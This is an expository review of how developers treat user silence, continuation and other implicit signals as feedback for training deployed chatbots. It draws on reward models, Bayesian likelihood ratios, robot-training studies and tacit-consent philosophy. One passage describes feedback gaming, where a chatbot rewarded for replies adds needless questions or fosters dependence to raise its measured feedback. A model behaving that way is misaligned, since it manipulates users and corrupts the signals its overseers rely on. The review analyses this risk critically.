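# Silence and continued use as feedback for training deployed language models

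## Silence, continuation and other implicit feedback

Companies that run chatbots keep records of users' conversations and continue training the underlying language models after release. The records help with this training because they show how people responded to real answers. A few people rate an answer, but most ask another question, press a button for a different answer, or close the window. Several developers have labelled answers as good or bad based on this behaviour, and have used the labels to change what their chatbots write.

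Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a written verdict. Implicit feedback is a judgement that somebody else infers from behaviour the user did not intend as a rating. Researchers use the two terms loosely. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emojis that people attach to answers from its Meta AI assistant, and calls the hearts implicit. They are explicit by the definition above, because a person taps a heart deliberately to react to an answer. Follow-up messages are borderline. In an example from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), a user who has just received a plot asks for a label on its y-axis, which is a request but also reveals that the first plot fell short.

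Silence means that the user gives no evaluation of an answer, such as a complaint, correction, rating or request for another answer. Continuation means that the user sends at least one more message after the answer. The two often occur together, since a user can make another request without commenting on the previous answer.

### How feedback reaches the chatbot

Labels usually act on a chatbot through a second model. A reward model takes a conversation and a candidate answer and produces a score. Developers train it on past answers that carry a label y, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, until the score approximates the probability of a 1:

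R(answer) = P(y = 1 | answer, conversation so far)

The formula follows *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. The formula has no term for quality, and R estimates only the chance of whatever signal y records, such as a reply or a heart from the user.

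Developers then use the score in one of two ways. In best-of-N selection, they leave the chatbot unchanged, and the system draws N candidate answers, scores them and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Irvine and colleagues drew four candidates in their first experiments, while Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, drew 20 from Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the new version close to the old one. In the usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the reward model on paid annotators' comparisons of answers. Han and colleagues kept such reward models for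 helpfulness and safety, and added one that predicts hearts.

### What the logs contain

Writing about implicit feedback often groups together signals that have little in common. Two of these signals are the absence of a complaint in the user's next message and the absence of a request to regenerate the answer, that is, to answer the same message again. Irvine and colleagues define the retry rate as the share of answers that users regenerate at least once, and they assume that every other answer was reasonable. The absence of a complaint is harder to establish, because someone has to decide what counts as a complaint. Liu and colleagues adopt an earlier scheme that has categories for praise, "no feedback" and four kinds of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something that was missing. A developer who counts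 only explicit statements of error as complaints will classify far more messages as silence than one who also counts rephrased requests.

Sending another message and keeping up a long conversation are both actions. Pang and colleagues label an answer 1 if another human message follows it and 0 otherwise. Irvine and colleagues track mean conversation length, which is the average number of user messages in a session. To label a single answer, they check whether at least K more messages follow it. When K is 1, their rule is the same as Pang's.

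Silence takes no effort and has many possible causes. The user may be content, may have missed the mistake, may not know about the feedback button or may have given up. Continuing the conversation takes some effort, so it is better evidence that the user still wants something from the chatbot. It is weak evidence about the last answer, though, because the next message may be a complaint. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, scored the tone of messages that Google's developers sent to an internal coding assistant. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones, so a long conversation with that assistant was more often a sign of trouble.

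When a user stops replying, developers can take the silence as a sign that the last answer was either bad or good. Pang and colleagues count it against the last answer, reasoning that people quit when a reply is poor. But people also quit when they came with one question and got a full answer. In the Google logs, about a third of conversations contained a single user message, and a rule that treats stopping as failure would mark the only answer in each of them as bad.

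Some signals, such as retention, come from outside the text. Retention is the share of users still using a product a given number of days after they started. Irvine and colleagues measure it at day 30, and Han and colleagues at days 8 to 14. Retention reflects a person's whole experience of a product, so it is hard to trace to any one answer.

### One conversation under five rules

Suppose a user is redecorating a room with 45 square metres of wall, and a litre of paint covers 10 square metres. The user asks how much paint two coats will take. The right answer is 9 litres, but the chatbot says 4.5, which is enough for one coat. The user moves on to colours without thanking the chatbot or checking the answer. The table follows this conversation through five turns, where a turn is one answer and what the user does next.

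| Answer, and what the user did next | In fact | No complaint | No regeneration | Another message | At least two more messages | Stopping means success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives 4.5 litres; the user accepts it and asks for colour ideas | bad | good | good | good | good | no label |
| 2. Suggests suitable colours; the user presses the button to see others | good | good | bad | good | good | no label |
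| 3. Suggests more colours; the user picks one and asks how to remove old drips of paint | good | good | good | good | good | no label |
| 4. Explains how to wipe off wet drips; the user objects that the paint dried years ago | bad | bad | good | good | bad | no label |
| 5. Explains how to sand the drips down; the user has what they need and leaves | good | good | good | bad | bad | good |

Four of the rules label every answer. Their labels match only on answers 1 and 3, and all four are wrong on answer 1, so combining the rules would not correct the error. Answer 1 is an invisible failure, a bad answer that the user does not notice or does not react to. The shortage becomes apparent when the tin runs out, after the conversation has ended.

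The other disagreements have separate causes. Nothing was wrong with answer 2; the user was browsing. Answer 4 counts as good under the "another message" rule because the user's objection is itself another message. Answer 5 counts as bad under both rules that look for further messages because it solved the problem and the user had no need to reply. Its label under the "no complaint" rule depends on the table's convention of treating no reply as no complaint. Liu and colleagues label user messages instead, so they give no label to a final answer that gets no reply.

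### Why developers want these signals

Users rarely give explicit ratings. Nam and colleagues sampled 372 developers at Google who had each made more than ten requests to the coding assistant between March and May 2025. These developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of their roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in 2% of their roughly 6,300 conversations. Han and colleagues report that hearts are even rarer, at about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages.

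Users of an older research chatbot, BlenderBot 3, gave ratings more often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed conversations that American adults held with it on a public website in 2022. In these conversations, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19% of conversations contained one, but users rated fewer than 5% of the chatbot's messages. The rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per user, per conversation or per message, and people who quote such figures sometimes confuse them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common claim that 1–3% of users leave ratings. It cites *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a 2024 work by Lounamaa, but neither paper measured the figure itself.

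Users who leave ratings also differ from those who don't. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, point out that the chance of a rating depends on the quality the developer wants to estimate. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them good, and one in 100 satisfied users leaves a rating but one in ten dissatisfied users does. The developer receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so a chatbot that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 29% of the time. When Morandi and Viswanathan simulated skewed ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a proxy for true quality, the plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. They also mention a live product whose ratings implied 34% quality, compared with 83% after correction, but their source is an earlier filing on the same method.

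Subject matter also skews the sample. Han and colleagues found that hearts are concentrated in conversations involving emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing, and that people often use one to end a conversation warmly.

Getting more ratings from users is difficult. Nam and colleagues attribute the shortage to people's reluctance to interrupt their work, and Chang and colleagues cite a field experiment on recommender systems as a sign that frequent requests can lower satisfaction. The ratings users do give contain little detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and short replies as noisy and skewed towards simple acceptance or rejection, and criticises machine-learning researchers for seldom asking why users offer so little.

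A rule based on whether users reply or retry can label every answer and include every user, because the end of the log also counts as an outcome. Heavy users have more influence, since someone who sends a hundred messages supplies a hundred labels. Irvine and colleagues assembled 50 million partial conversations, recording how many messages followed each one and whether the user asked for regeneration. By comparison, their app requests star ratings for only 5% of answers. The behavioural labels also add no annotation cost, whereas the standard method requires contractors to rank tens of thousands of answers.

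Implicit feedback also comes from real use, whereas paid annotators often work on prompts that researchers chose. Pang and colleagues argue that actual users are the closest available match to future users. But real use has its own distortions. Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of participants as conducting adversarial conversations or sending toxic messages.

Search engines and recommender systems set the precedent for using implicit feedback. Chang and colleagues note that clicks are among the most important signals for ranking search results, but chatbots offer few links to click. They instead recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and tracked their eyes by webcam. A reward model that used both kinds of data predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text. The 64% figure is slightly inflated because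 they used the whole dataset to choose the 50 most useful measurements. Without that step, accuracy was 61%.

There is stronger evidence for the value of what users write than for the value of their silence. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a model fixes more errors when it revises an answer using the user's feedback, yet language models acting as judges often prefer the revision made without it. One speculative explanation in the paper is that users supply information the model does not already have. These findings apply to users who say what went wrong, and few do. In the Google logs, about 7% of turns had a negative tone, about 1% a positive one and about 75% a neutral one, with opening messages making up the rest. Wang and colleagues describe a public collection of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in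 12%, satisfaction in 5% and neither in at least 83%. A developer who wants a label for every answer therefore has to decide how to interpret the majority of turns, which express neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction.

The BlenderBot 3 data give reason to doubt that silence and continuation measure approval. Crowdworkers judged 82.5% of the chatbot's unrated messages to be good, compared with 83.1% of all its messages and 89.7% of those that users had liked, so the lack of a rating added almost no information beyond the chatbot's average quality. How much information a lack of complaint adds depends on the complaint probability, which is the chance that a user who receives a bad answer says so in a way the system can record.

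Training a model to produce these signals can also change what they indicate. In ordinary logs, the chatbot was not rewarded for replies. Once replies earn a reward, training favours whatever brings them about, whether that is a better answer or a needless question at the end of a complete one. Adding the needless question is feedback gaming, which raises the measured feedback by influencing the user or the measurement instead of improving the answers. Continued use can also turn into dependence, meaning use that a person finds hard to stop or would not endorse on reflection, and developers cannot detect this by counting messages. Chai Research and Meta have both tried rewarding continuation, with mixed results.

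## When silence is evidence of approval

Silence supports the view that an answer was good only as far as users are more likely to stay silent after a good answer than after a bad one. If they said nothing after 90% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones, a developer who observed silence would learn nothing about the answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

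odds of good after silence = odds of good beforehand × P(silence | good) / P(silence | bad)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Silence counts in favour of the answer when this ratio is above 1 and against it when the ratio is below 1.

### A thousand answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them bad, and users complain about 20% of the bad answers and none of the good ones. They stay silent about 160 bad answers and all 800 good ones, for 960 silences in total. An answer that draws no complaint therefore has an 800/960, or 83.3%, chance of being good, compared with 80% for all answers. Silence is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely after a good answer as after a bad one, and this likelihood ratio raises the odds that the answer is good from 4:1 to 5:1.

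Before seeing the user's reaction, the developer could already estimate that an answer had an 80% chance of being good. Silence raises that estimate by only 3.3 percentage points. A complaint is far more informative, because in this example it proves that the answer was bad. The revised estimates must still average 80% across all 1,000 answers, so silence, which follows 96% of them, cannot change the estimate much.

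The table keeps the 200 bad answers and changes only the complaint probability.

| Complaint probability | Bad answers met with silence | Chance that an answer met with silence is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 160 | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 88.9% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 95.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Even the 83.3% is high mostly because the chatbot was right 80% of the time to begin with. If half of its answers were bad and the complaint probability stayed the same, silence would raise the estimate from 50% to 55.6%, and a developer who labelled every silent turn as good would mislabel 44% of them. This labelling rule therefore does worst on difficult subjects, where chatbots make more mistakes.

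The assumption that nobody complains about good answers is generous. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes a study in which eight people supervised a simulated robot arm and took over when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Correcting a robot is harder than pointing out a mistake, since a person may rightly see that the robot is failing and still steer it badly. But people who object can be wrong, and each mistaken objection removes a good answer from the silent group. If users complained about 2% of the good answers in the example, 784 good answers and 160 bad ones would get no complaint, and the estimate would fall to 83.1%.

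If users object more often to good answers than to bad ones, silence becomes evidence that an answer is bad. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter may ask for changes to a promising draft and abandon a hopeless one without comment. Suppose 800 of 1,000 drafts are good, and users request changes to 30% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones. Silence then follows 560 good drafts and 160 bad ones, so the chance that a silent draft is good falls from 80% to 77.8%. A developer who counts requests for changes as complaints would then be training the model against the drafts that are more likely to be good.

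Comparing two chatbots by how often their users stay silent has a similar weakness. Users of the chatbot in the example stay silent after 96% of its answers. A worse chatbot might give 300 bad answers in 1,000 but make mistakes that are harder to spot, so that users complain about only a tenth of them. Its users would stay silent after 97% of its answers, and it would appear better. The comparison is sound when users are equally likely to complain about both chatbots' mistakes, which is more plausible for two similar versions of one product than for products with different users or tasks.

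### What has to happen before a user complains

A complaint probability of 0.2 may sound low, but it does not require unusually passive users. The user has to notice the fault, think it worth raising, and then say so in a way the system can record. Suppose users notice half of all faults, think half of those worth raising, and report 80% of the ones they think worth raising:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2

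Of the 200 users who receive a bad answer, 100 notice the fault, 50 of those think it worth mentioning, and 40 of those report it. The 160 silent users are the 100 who did not notice the fault, the 50 who noticed but did not think it worth mentioning, and 10 who thought it worth mentioning but left no usable record, perhaps because they complained to a colleague.

The split helps a developer decide what to fix. A better feedback button affects only the final step. If it worked perfectly, the complaint probability would rise to 0.25 and the chance that a silent answer is good would rise to 84.2%. If users instead noticed every fault, the complaint probability would be 0.4 and that chance would be 87%. Showing sources or running the generated code in front of the user could therefore strengthen silence as evidence more than a more prominent thumbs-down would. These figures are illustrative,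 but researchers have measured how often users miss failures, and a developer can estimate the complaint probability by auditing a sample of silent answers.

Silence in this example is also better evidence that the user approved than that the answer was good. The 100 users who missed the fault had no objection, and most would probably have said they were happy if asked. Together with the 800 who received a good answer, they make up 900 of the 960 silent users. A silent user therefore has a 93.8% chance of having had no objection, but only an 83.3% chance of having received a good answer. A company that wants to know whether its customers are content could reasonably use the higher figure, but a developer choosing answers for the model to imitate needs the lower one.

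Silence from several users is much stronger evidence than silence from one only if they would notice different faults. If an answer has an 80% chance of being good, and each of ten users would independently complain about a bad one 20% of the time, all ten would let a bad answer pass about 11% of the time. Their silence therefore raises the estimate that the answer is good from 80% to 97%. But suppose no user would notice the fault in half of the bad answers, and every user would notice it in the other half and complain 40% of the time. The average complaint rate is still 20%, but ten silences raise the estimate only to 88.8%, and a million would leave it below 89%. Popular misconceptions and plausible invented references are the kind of fault every user misses, because people who ask about a subject tend to share gaps in their knowledge.

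Sometimes the chance of noticing is zero because nobody is looking. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, accounted for this in a robot that learns to push a cup to a marked place on a table. While a person is watching, the robot tries both actions the person has not yet seen and actions that have earned more praise than criticism. When left alone, it keeps to the praised actions where it can, and it does not count the lack of criticism as praise. In simulation, with a supervisor who watched only two blocks of ten episodes out of 100, this robot collected 44% more reward over the whole run than one that ignored attention. With a supervisor who watched throughout, the advantage was 6%. A trial on a real robot with ten participants also favored this method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experimenters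 told the robot when someone was watching. A chat log does not record whether the user was paying attention, so it shows the same silence after an answer the user read closely as after one left in a forgotten browser tab.

The setting also affects how much people say. *FLUID* (2026) compares two collections of recordings in which a human instructor guides someone through a practical task such as making coffee. Instructors said nothing after 69.6% of completed steps when learners worked at their own pace, but after only 21.9% when instructors led the task. The comparison doesn't measure how often the silent instructors had overlooked a mistake, so it gives no likelihood ratio for either setting. Still, the large difference in how often instructors were silent is a reason not to apply a ratio from one product to another.

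### Trainers who reward and trainers who scold

Chat users rarely try to teach. People who do teach a machine with rewards and punishments often don't respond to some actions, and what they mean by their silence varies. Dog trainers commonly give treats for good behaviour and nothing for bad behaviour, so a dog can take the lack of a treat as a sign that it did something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, the lack of a scolding suggests that the trainer approves.

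In 2014 Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, expressed this idea as a probability model, and Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, developed it further. The trainer first compares the learner's action with the behaviour she wants, and misjudges it with probability ε. If she believes the action was correct, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives a reward. If she believes it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise gives a punishment. Silence can therefore arise through a correct judgement or a mistaken one:

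P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − 2ε)(μ+ − μ−). If the trainer is right more often than not, silence is evidence for the action when μ+ is larger than μ− and against it when μ+ is smaller.

A trainer who usually rewards good actions and ignores bad ones might have μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and an error rate of 0.05. She stays silent after a correct action with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and after a wrong one with probability 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. If the learner was 80% sure that its action was correct, her silence should reduce that to 39%. The table compares her with other kinds of trainer who have the same error rate. The last row describes the chat user from the 1,000-answer example, who never praises and makes no false complaints.

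| Trainer | μ+ | μ− | Silent after a correct action | Silent after a wrong action | Chance that the action was correct, given silence (80% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 39% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 80% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 96% |
| Inactive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 80% |
| Chat user in the example (no error) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 83% |

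To find out which strategies people use, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the screen, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the volunteer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers called a strategy balanced if the volunteer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones. They called it reward-focused if only the correct actions passed that mark, punishment-focused if only the wrong ones did, and inactive if neither did. They counted 93 balanced training sessions, 125 reward-focused, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. (The 2014 paper gives the same numbers as counts of participants, but only 105 people completed a session.)

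Treating silence as approval suits the punishment-focused strategy, in which trainers punish errors but usually don't respond to successes. Under 3% of sessions used it. Recruitment partly explains this, because the researchers advertised in online groups for dog trainers, many of whom favour rewards. But the strategy was also rare among paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whom the researchers recruited without regard to dogs. Of these workers' 519 sessions, 446 were balanced, 59 were reward-focused and only 4 were punishment-focused. The categories are coarse, however, and a balanced trainer who responds to every mistake but only three-quarters of successes still gives a learner some reason to take silence as approval.

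In 6.9% of sessions in one study, the volunteers switched from only rewarding correct actions to also punishing mistakes. Loftin and colleagues suggest that once the dog was mostly right, its errors became worth remarking on. Silence after a wrong action was normal early in these sessions but unusual by the end, so a fixed interpretation of silence would fail for the same person within a few minutes.

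### Working out what a trainer's silence means

Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on the model. SABL, short for strategy-aware Bayesian learning, starts by giving every possible action in a situation the same probability of being the right one. After each attempt, it multiplies each action's probability by how likely the trainer's response would be if that action were right, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It needs values of μ+ and μ− in advance. If those values describe a punishment-focused trainer but the actual trainer is reward-focused, SABL will treat her silence after each mistake as encouragement, and the researchers warn that such an error can severely damage learning. If μ+ equals μ−, SABL ignores silence.

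I-SABL, the inferring version, estimates the strategy during training. Explicit rewards and punishments soon reveal the right action in some situations. The algorithm can then check how often this trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions in those situations, and use the answer to interpret her silence elsewhere. In practice it alternates between the two tasks. It takes its current guess about the right actions, works out how well every combination of μ+ and μ− would explain the record, and then picks for each situation the action with the highest value of

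α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

Here α is positive, and β is the evidence from a silence, averaged over all strategies with more weight on those that fit the record. A negative β means this trainer's silence tends to follow mistakes. The algorithm repeats the two steps until its chosen actions stop changing.

If the learner knew the exact strategy of the reward-focused trainer above, a reward would add ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to an action's score and a silence would add ln(0.14/0.86) = −1.82, so two silences would outweigh one reward.

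In the first study, 53% of SABL sessions ended with a fully trained dog, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers to add up. SABL had assumed a balanced trainer, so none of that advantage came from interpreting silence. The second study tested directly whether interpreting silence helps, by comparing SABL with I-SABL. Half of the I-SABL sessions ended with a fully correct policy, compared with 23% for SABL, and I-SABL needed significantly fewer attempts. Only 26 people completed a session, and nearly all of them had experience training dogs. Most sessions were reward-focused, so the best evidence in this work that a learner can learn from silence comes mainly from people whose silence meant that the dog had made a mistake.

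The method would be hard to apply to a chatbot because it needs explicit feedback from the same person whose silence it interprets. The volunteers responded to most of the dog's actions, whereas the Google developers in the previous section averaged less than one rating each over almost three months. Loftin and colleagues would also class the chat user in the last row of the table as inactive, a strategy they describe as impractical for training. A developer could pool users and estimate one strategy for everybody, but would then interpret all silence the same way even though people stay silent for different reasons. The model also uses the same error rate for correct and incorrect actions. Chat users probably accept bad answers far more often than they reject good ones, so a realistic version would need two rates.

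### Telling teachers what their silence means

A developer could also try to settle the meaning of silence by telling users what it means. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) with 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. A learning program then played 1,000 practice rounds, using the volunteers' judgements to guide its moves. On average, the volunteers were silent 30% of the time.

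At first the experimenters did not tell the 26 participants what silence meant. They then told 13 that Pac-Man would treat silence as a sign that it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would treat silence as a sign that it could have done better. Both groups judged mirror images of the games they had already seen, so the experimenters could compare judgments of identical moves. The table gives the learner's average score over the 1,000 rounds on two game boards. The simulated teacher was programmed with one winning way to play and objected when the learner departed from it.

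| Source of the judgements | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, silence not explained | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant good made their judgements less useful, and on board 3 it removed about 70% of the benefit of having a human teacher. Telling them that silence meant bad made little difference. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may already tend to mean silence as approval, and that instructing them to do so only interferes with the habit. Another possible explanation is that the group told that silence meant good was also told to press the "correct" key only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, which may have reduced the explicit praise the learner received.

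Using the judgements people gave before any explanation, the researchers varied how the learner interpreted silence. Counting silence as good improved performance, significantly so on board 3, although they show this only in learning curves and don't print the numbers. It was the better choice even for teachers who had been told that silence meant bad, so the learner did best by disregarding the instructions. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless cites the experiment as showing that a learner must adjust its interpretation of silence to the instructions.

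Cederborg and colleagues caution that counting silence as good could have helped simply by steering the learner towards moves that a competent person had made, whatever the teachers meant by saying nothing. The moves in the recordings came from the experimenters' own games and were already better than random. The learner did significantly better when the researchers replaced every judgement with "good" than when they replaced every judgement with "bad". In terms of Bayes' rule, the gain could come from high odds beforehand with a likelihood ratio of 1. The same doubt applies to a chatbot that improves after training on its silent turns, if most of its answers were good anyway. Comparing it with a version trained on all the answers, including those that drew complaints, would help to separate the two explanations.

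### Silence as a choice

The models so far treat the chance of silence as a number to measure. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from what the person wants. They treat human behaviour towards a robot as a choice from a set of options, each of which leads to some robot behaviour. People usually choose the option that leads to the better behaviour, but not always:

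P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, and it is unrelated to the β in I-SABL. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the best option.

In Jeon and colleagues' example of a robot's off switch, the person can press the switch, which keeps the robot where it is, or do nothing, which lets it carry on with its plan. On this account, someone who does nothing prefers the robot's plan to a halt, though the plan may still be poor. A robot that records only the presses misses this information. When Jeon and colleagues model reward and punishment, however, they do not include silence, and the person's only options are +1 and −1.

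Their formula leaves out the effort of responding, which matters a good deal in a chat window. Suppose β is 1, a complaint about a bad answer brings an improvement worth 2 to the user, and a complaint about a good answer brings nothing. If complaining takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1, the user stays silent after 73% of good answers and 27% of bad ones, and silence raises the estimated probability that an answer was good from 80% to 92%. If the effort is equivalent to a loss of 4, the user stays silent after 98% of good answers and 88% of bad ones, and the estimate rises only to 82%. As the effort grows, users stay silent after nearly all answers, good or bad, so silence provides little evidence of approval.

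Jeon and colleagues warn that relying on a set of options the developer cannot observe is risky, because the developer may get the set wrong. A user who has not noticed a mistake does not choose between silence and complaining. Silence is that user's only option, so the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever the quality of the answer, and the developer should infer nothing from it. Other users have more options than the developer allows for. They can correct the answer themselves, ask another chatbot or phone a friend, and the log records all of these as silence.

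The meaning of silence also depends on what the user expected. Jeon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how well it did compared with their expectations. If chat users behave similarly, those who expect little from a chatbot will accept mediocre answers without complaint, and their silence should count as weaker evidence of approval than silence from someone who expects a correct answer every time.

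### When nobody takes the wheel

Roboticists have trained machines on the moments when a supervisor does nothing. In *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a human expert watched a one-tenth-scale car drive itself and took over when it drove badly. The program learns a cost Q for each action in each situation, and the expert's behaviour puts limits on that cost. While the expert leaves the car alone, its actions count as good enough, so their cost has to stay below a threshold B. The last 15 steps before a takeover count as bad and have to cost more than B, since the trouble began before the expert reacted. During the takeover, the expert's action has to cost less than any alternative.

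This way of treating the moments before a takeover is also useful outside robotics. A complaint can show that an earlier silence was misleading, and the program then removes the good label from that stretch. If a user tells a chatbot in the fifth message that its first answer was wrong, a developer can likewise remove the good label from that answer, provided the labelling process goes back that far.

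The results mostly favour using non-intervention. In simulation, the program made fewer errors than all three comparison methods for a given amount of driving data. On the real car, Spencer and colleagues compared it with a method that learned only from the takeovers. That method needed just 560 samples of driving to turn a corner without collisions, compared with 1,120 for the program, but the car then weaved from side to side. Its score for jerky steering was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the program and 0.0114 for the human. The takeover-only method had learned mostly from an expert steering sharply away from walls, without the examples of ordinary, smooth driving from the stretches where the expert didn't intervene.

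The experiment also satisfies conditions that chat logs do not. Spencer and colleagues assume that the expert takes over as soon as the car leaves the good-enough region, so the probability of a complaint is 1. This is reasonable for a trained person who is watching one car and can see a wall coming. When they simulated an expert who tolerated worse driving before stepping in, the car failed to learn. In a separate driving game with an inconsistent expert, some bad driving was labelled good, and the learner's performance levelled off below what a more demanding method achieved. *MILE* (2025) objects that earlier methods use non-intervention without modelling why the expert chose it, and proposes a model of when people intervene.

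"Good enough" is also a weaker label than "best". Spencer and colleagues want a car that the expert has no reason to correct, so they need only a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable driving. But in best-of-N selection, a reward model has to rank several candidate answers that may all be acceptable. Silence helps little with that ranking, because a user who would have accepted any of the candidates would have responded to each in the same way.

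### Silence as consent

Political philosophers have asked a related question, whether citizens who never explicitly agreed to their government have still consented to it. In "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation" (1976), A. John Simmons accepts that people can consent by remaining silent. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that next week's meeting will move to another day and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and the members have thereby agreed to the change. Simmons then sets out five conditions that distinguish this silence from that of someone who is asleep or does not know that a question has been asked.

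Silence can show consent only if the situation clearly calls for consent and the person knows that it does. Most chat users don't meet the second condition. The user who asked how much paint to buy had no reason to think that moving on to colours would be taken as a judgement of the calculation. A line in the terms of service about improving the product would not change that, since it does not present any particular answer for approval.

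There also has to be a definite period for objections, and the person has to know how to object. A chatbot with a thumbs-down button under every answer meets only part of this condition, because it gives users a way to object but sets no period for doing so, and some users never learn what the button is for.

Simmons also requires that the person can tell when the time for objecting ends. In the boardroom, it ends when the chairman moves to the next item. A developer ends it by choosing a date to export the logs or by treating the user's next message as the deadline, and the user doesn't know about either. Someone who runs out of paint on Saturday may not know that the conversation became a training example on Thursday.

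For silence to be evidence of approval, people must have a reasonable and fairly easy way to object. Chat users have one, since they can press a button or type "that's wrong". But these options only help users who already have an objection, not those who haven't noticed the fault.

Finally, objecting must not have extremely harmful consequences for the person. Complaining to a chatbot usually takes only a few seconds. An employee who believes that managers read the logs might hesitate to admit relying on a wrong answer, but the consequences would seldom be as severe as those Simmons has in mind.

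The typical chat user therefore meets the conditions that objecting be easy and safe, but fails most of the conditions about knowing that silence counts. Silence can still be evidence, because evidence does not depend on intentions. An empty plate is evidence that the diner liked the food, even if the diner meant no compliment. Simmons' conditions apply to a stronger claim, that the user approved of the answer and shares responsibility for what the developer does with it. Even a very high likelihood ratio cannot establish that claim.

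Some products could meet all five conditions. Suppose a coding assistant displays a change to a file, with a 30-second countdown and a notice that the change will be applied when time runs out unless the user presses "stop". A user who is watching the screen and lets the time run out has consented to the change. But that consent is evidence that the change is correct only if the user read it and would have recognised a bug.

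## How training pipelines label a turn without a complaint

In most recent pipelines, a language model labels whether the user's next message contains a complaint, and that label determines how the previous answer enters the training data. The pipelines use complaints in broadly similar ways but differ more in how they treat turns without one. Some drop these turns, some count them as successes, and some keep them with almost no weight.

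### From a log to a label

The user who asked how much paint two coats would need was told 4.5 litres instead of 9, and then asked for colour ideas. A pipeline first splits the log into units, each with one answer, the conversation before it and the user's next message. A classifier then categorises how that message relates to the answer, and a rule turns the category into a training label. The developer trains the chatbot on the labelled units. In this example, the unit pairs the wrong figure with the question about colours, so its label depends on how the pipeline treats a message that doesn't mention the answer.

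A pipeline that learns from the user's next message discards the last answer in each conversation, because no message follows it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) started with about 20,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. It dropped about 6,000 that contained a single question and answer, and the other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 answers that were followed by a user message. If every conversation ended with an answer, the method discarded about 20,000 of 70,000 answers, or 29%, whether the user had left satisfied or given up.

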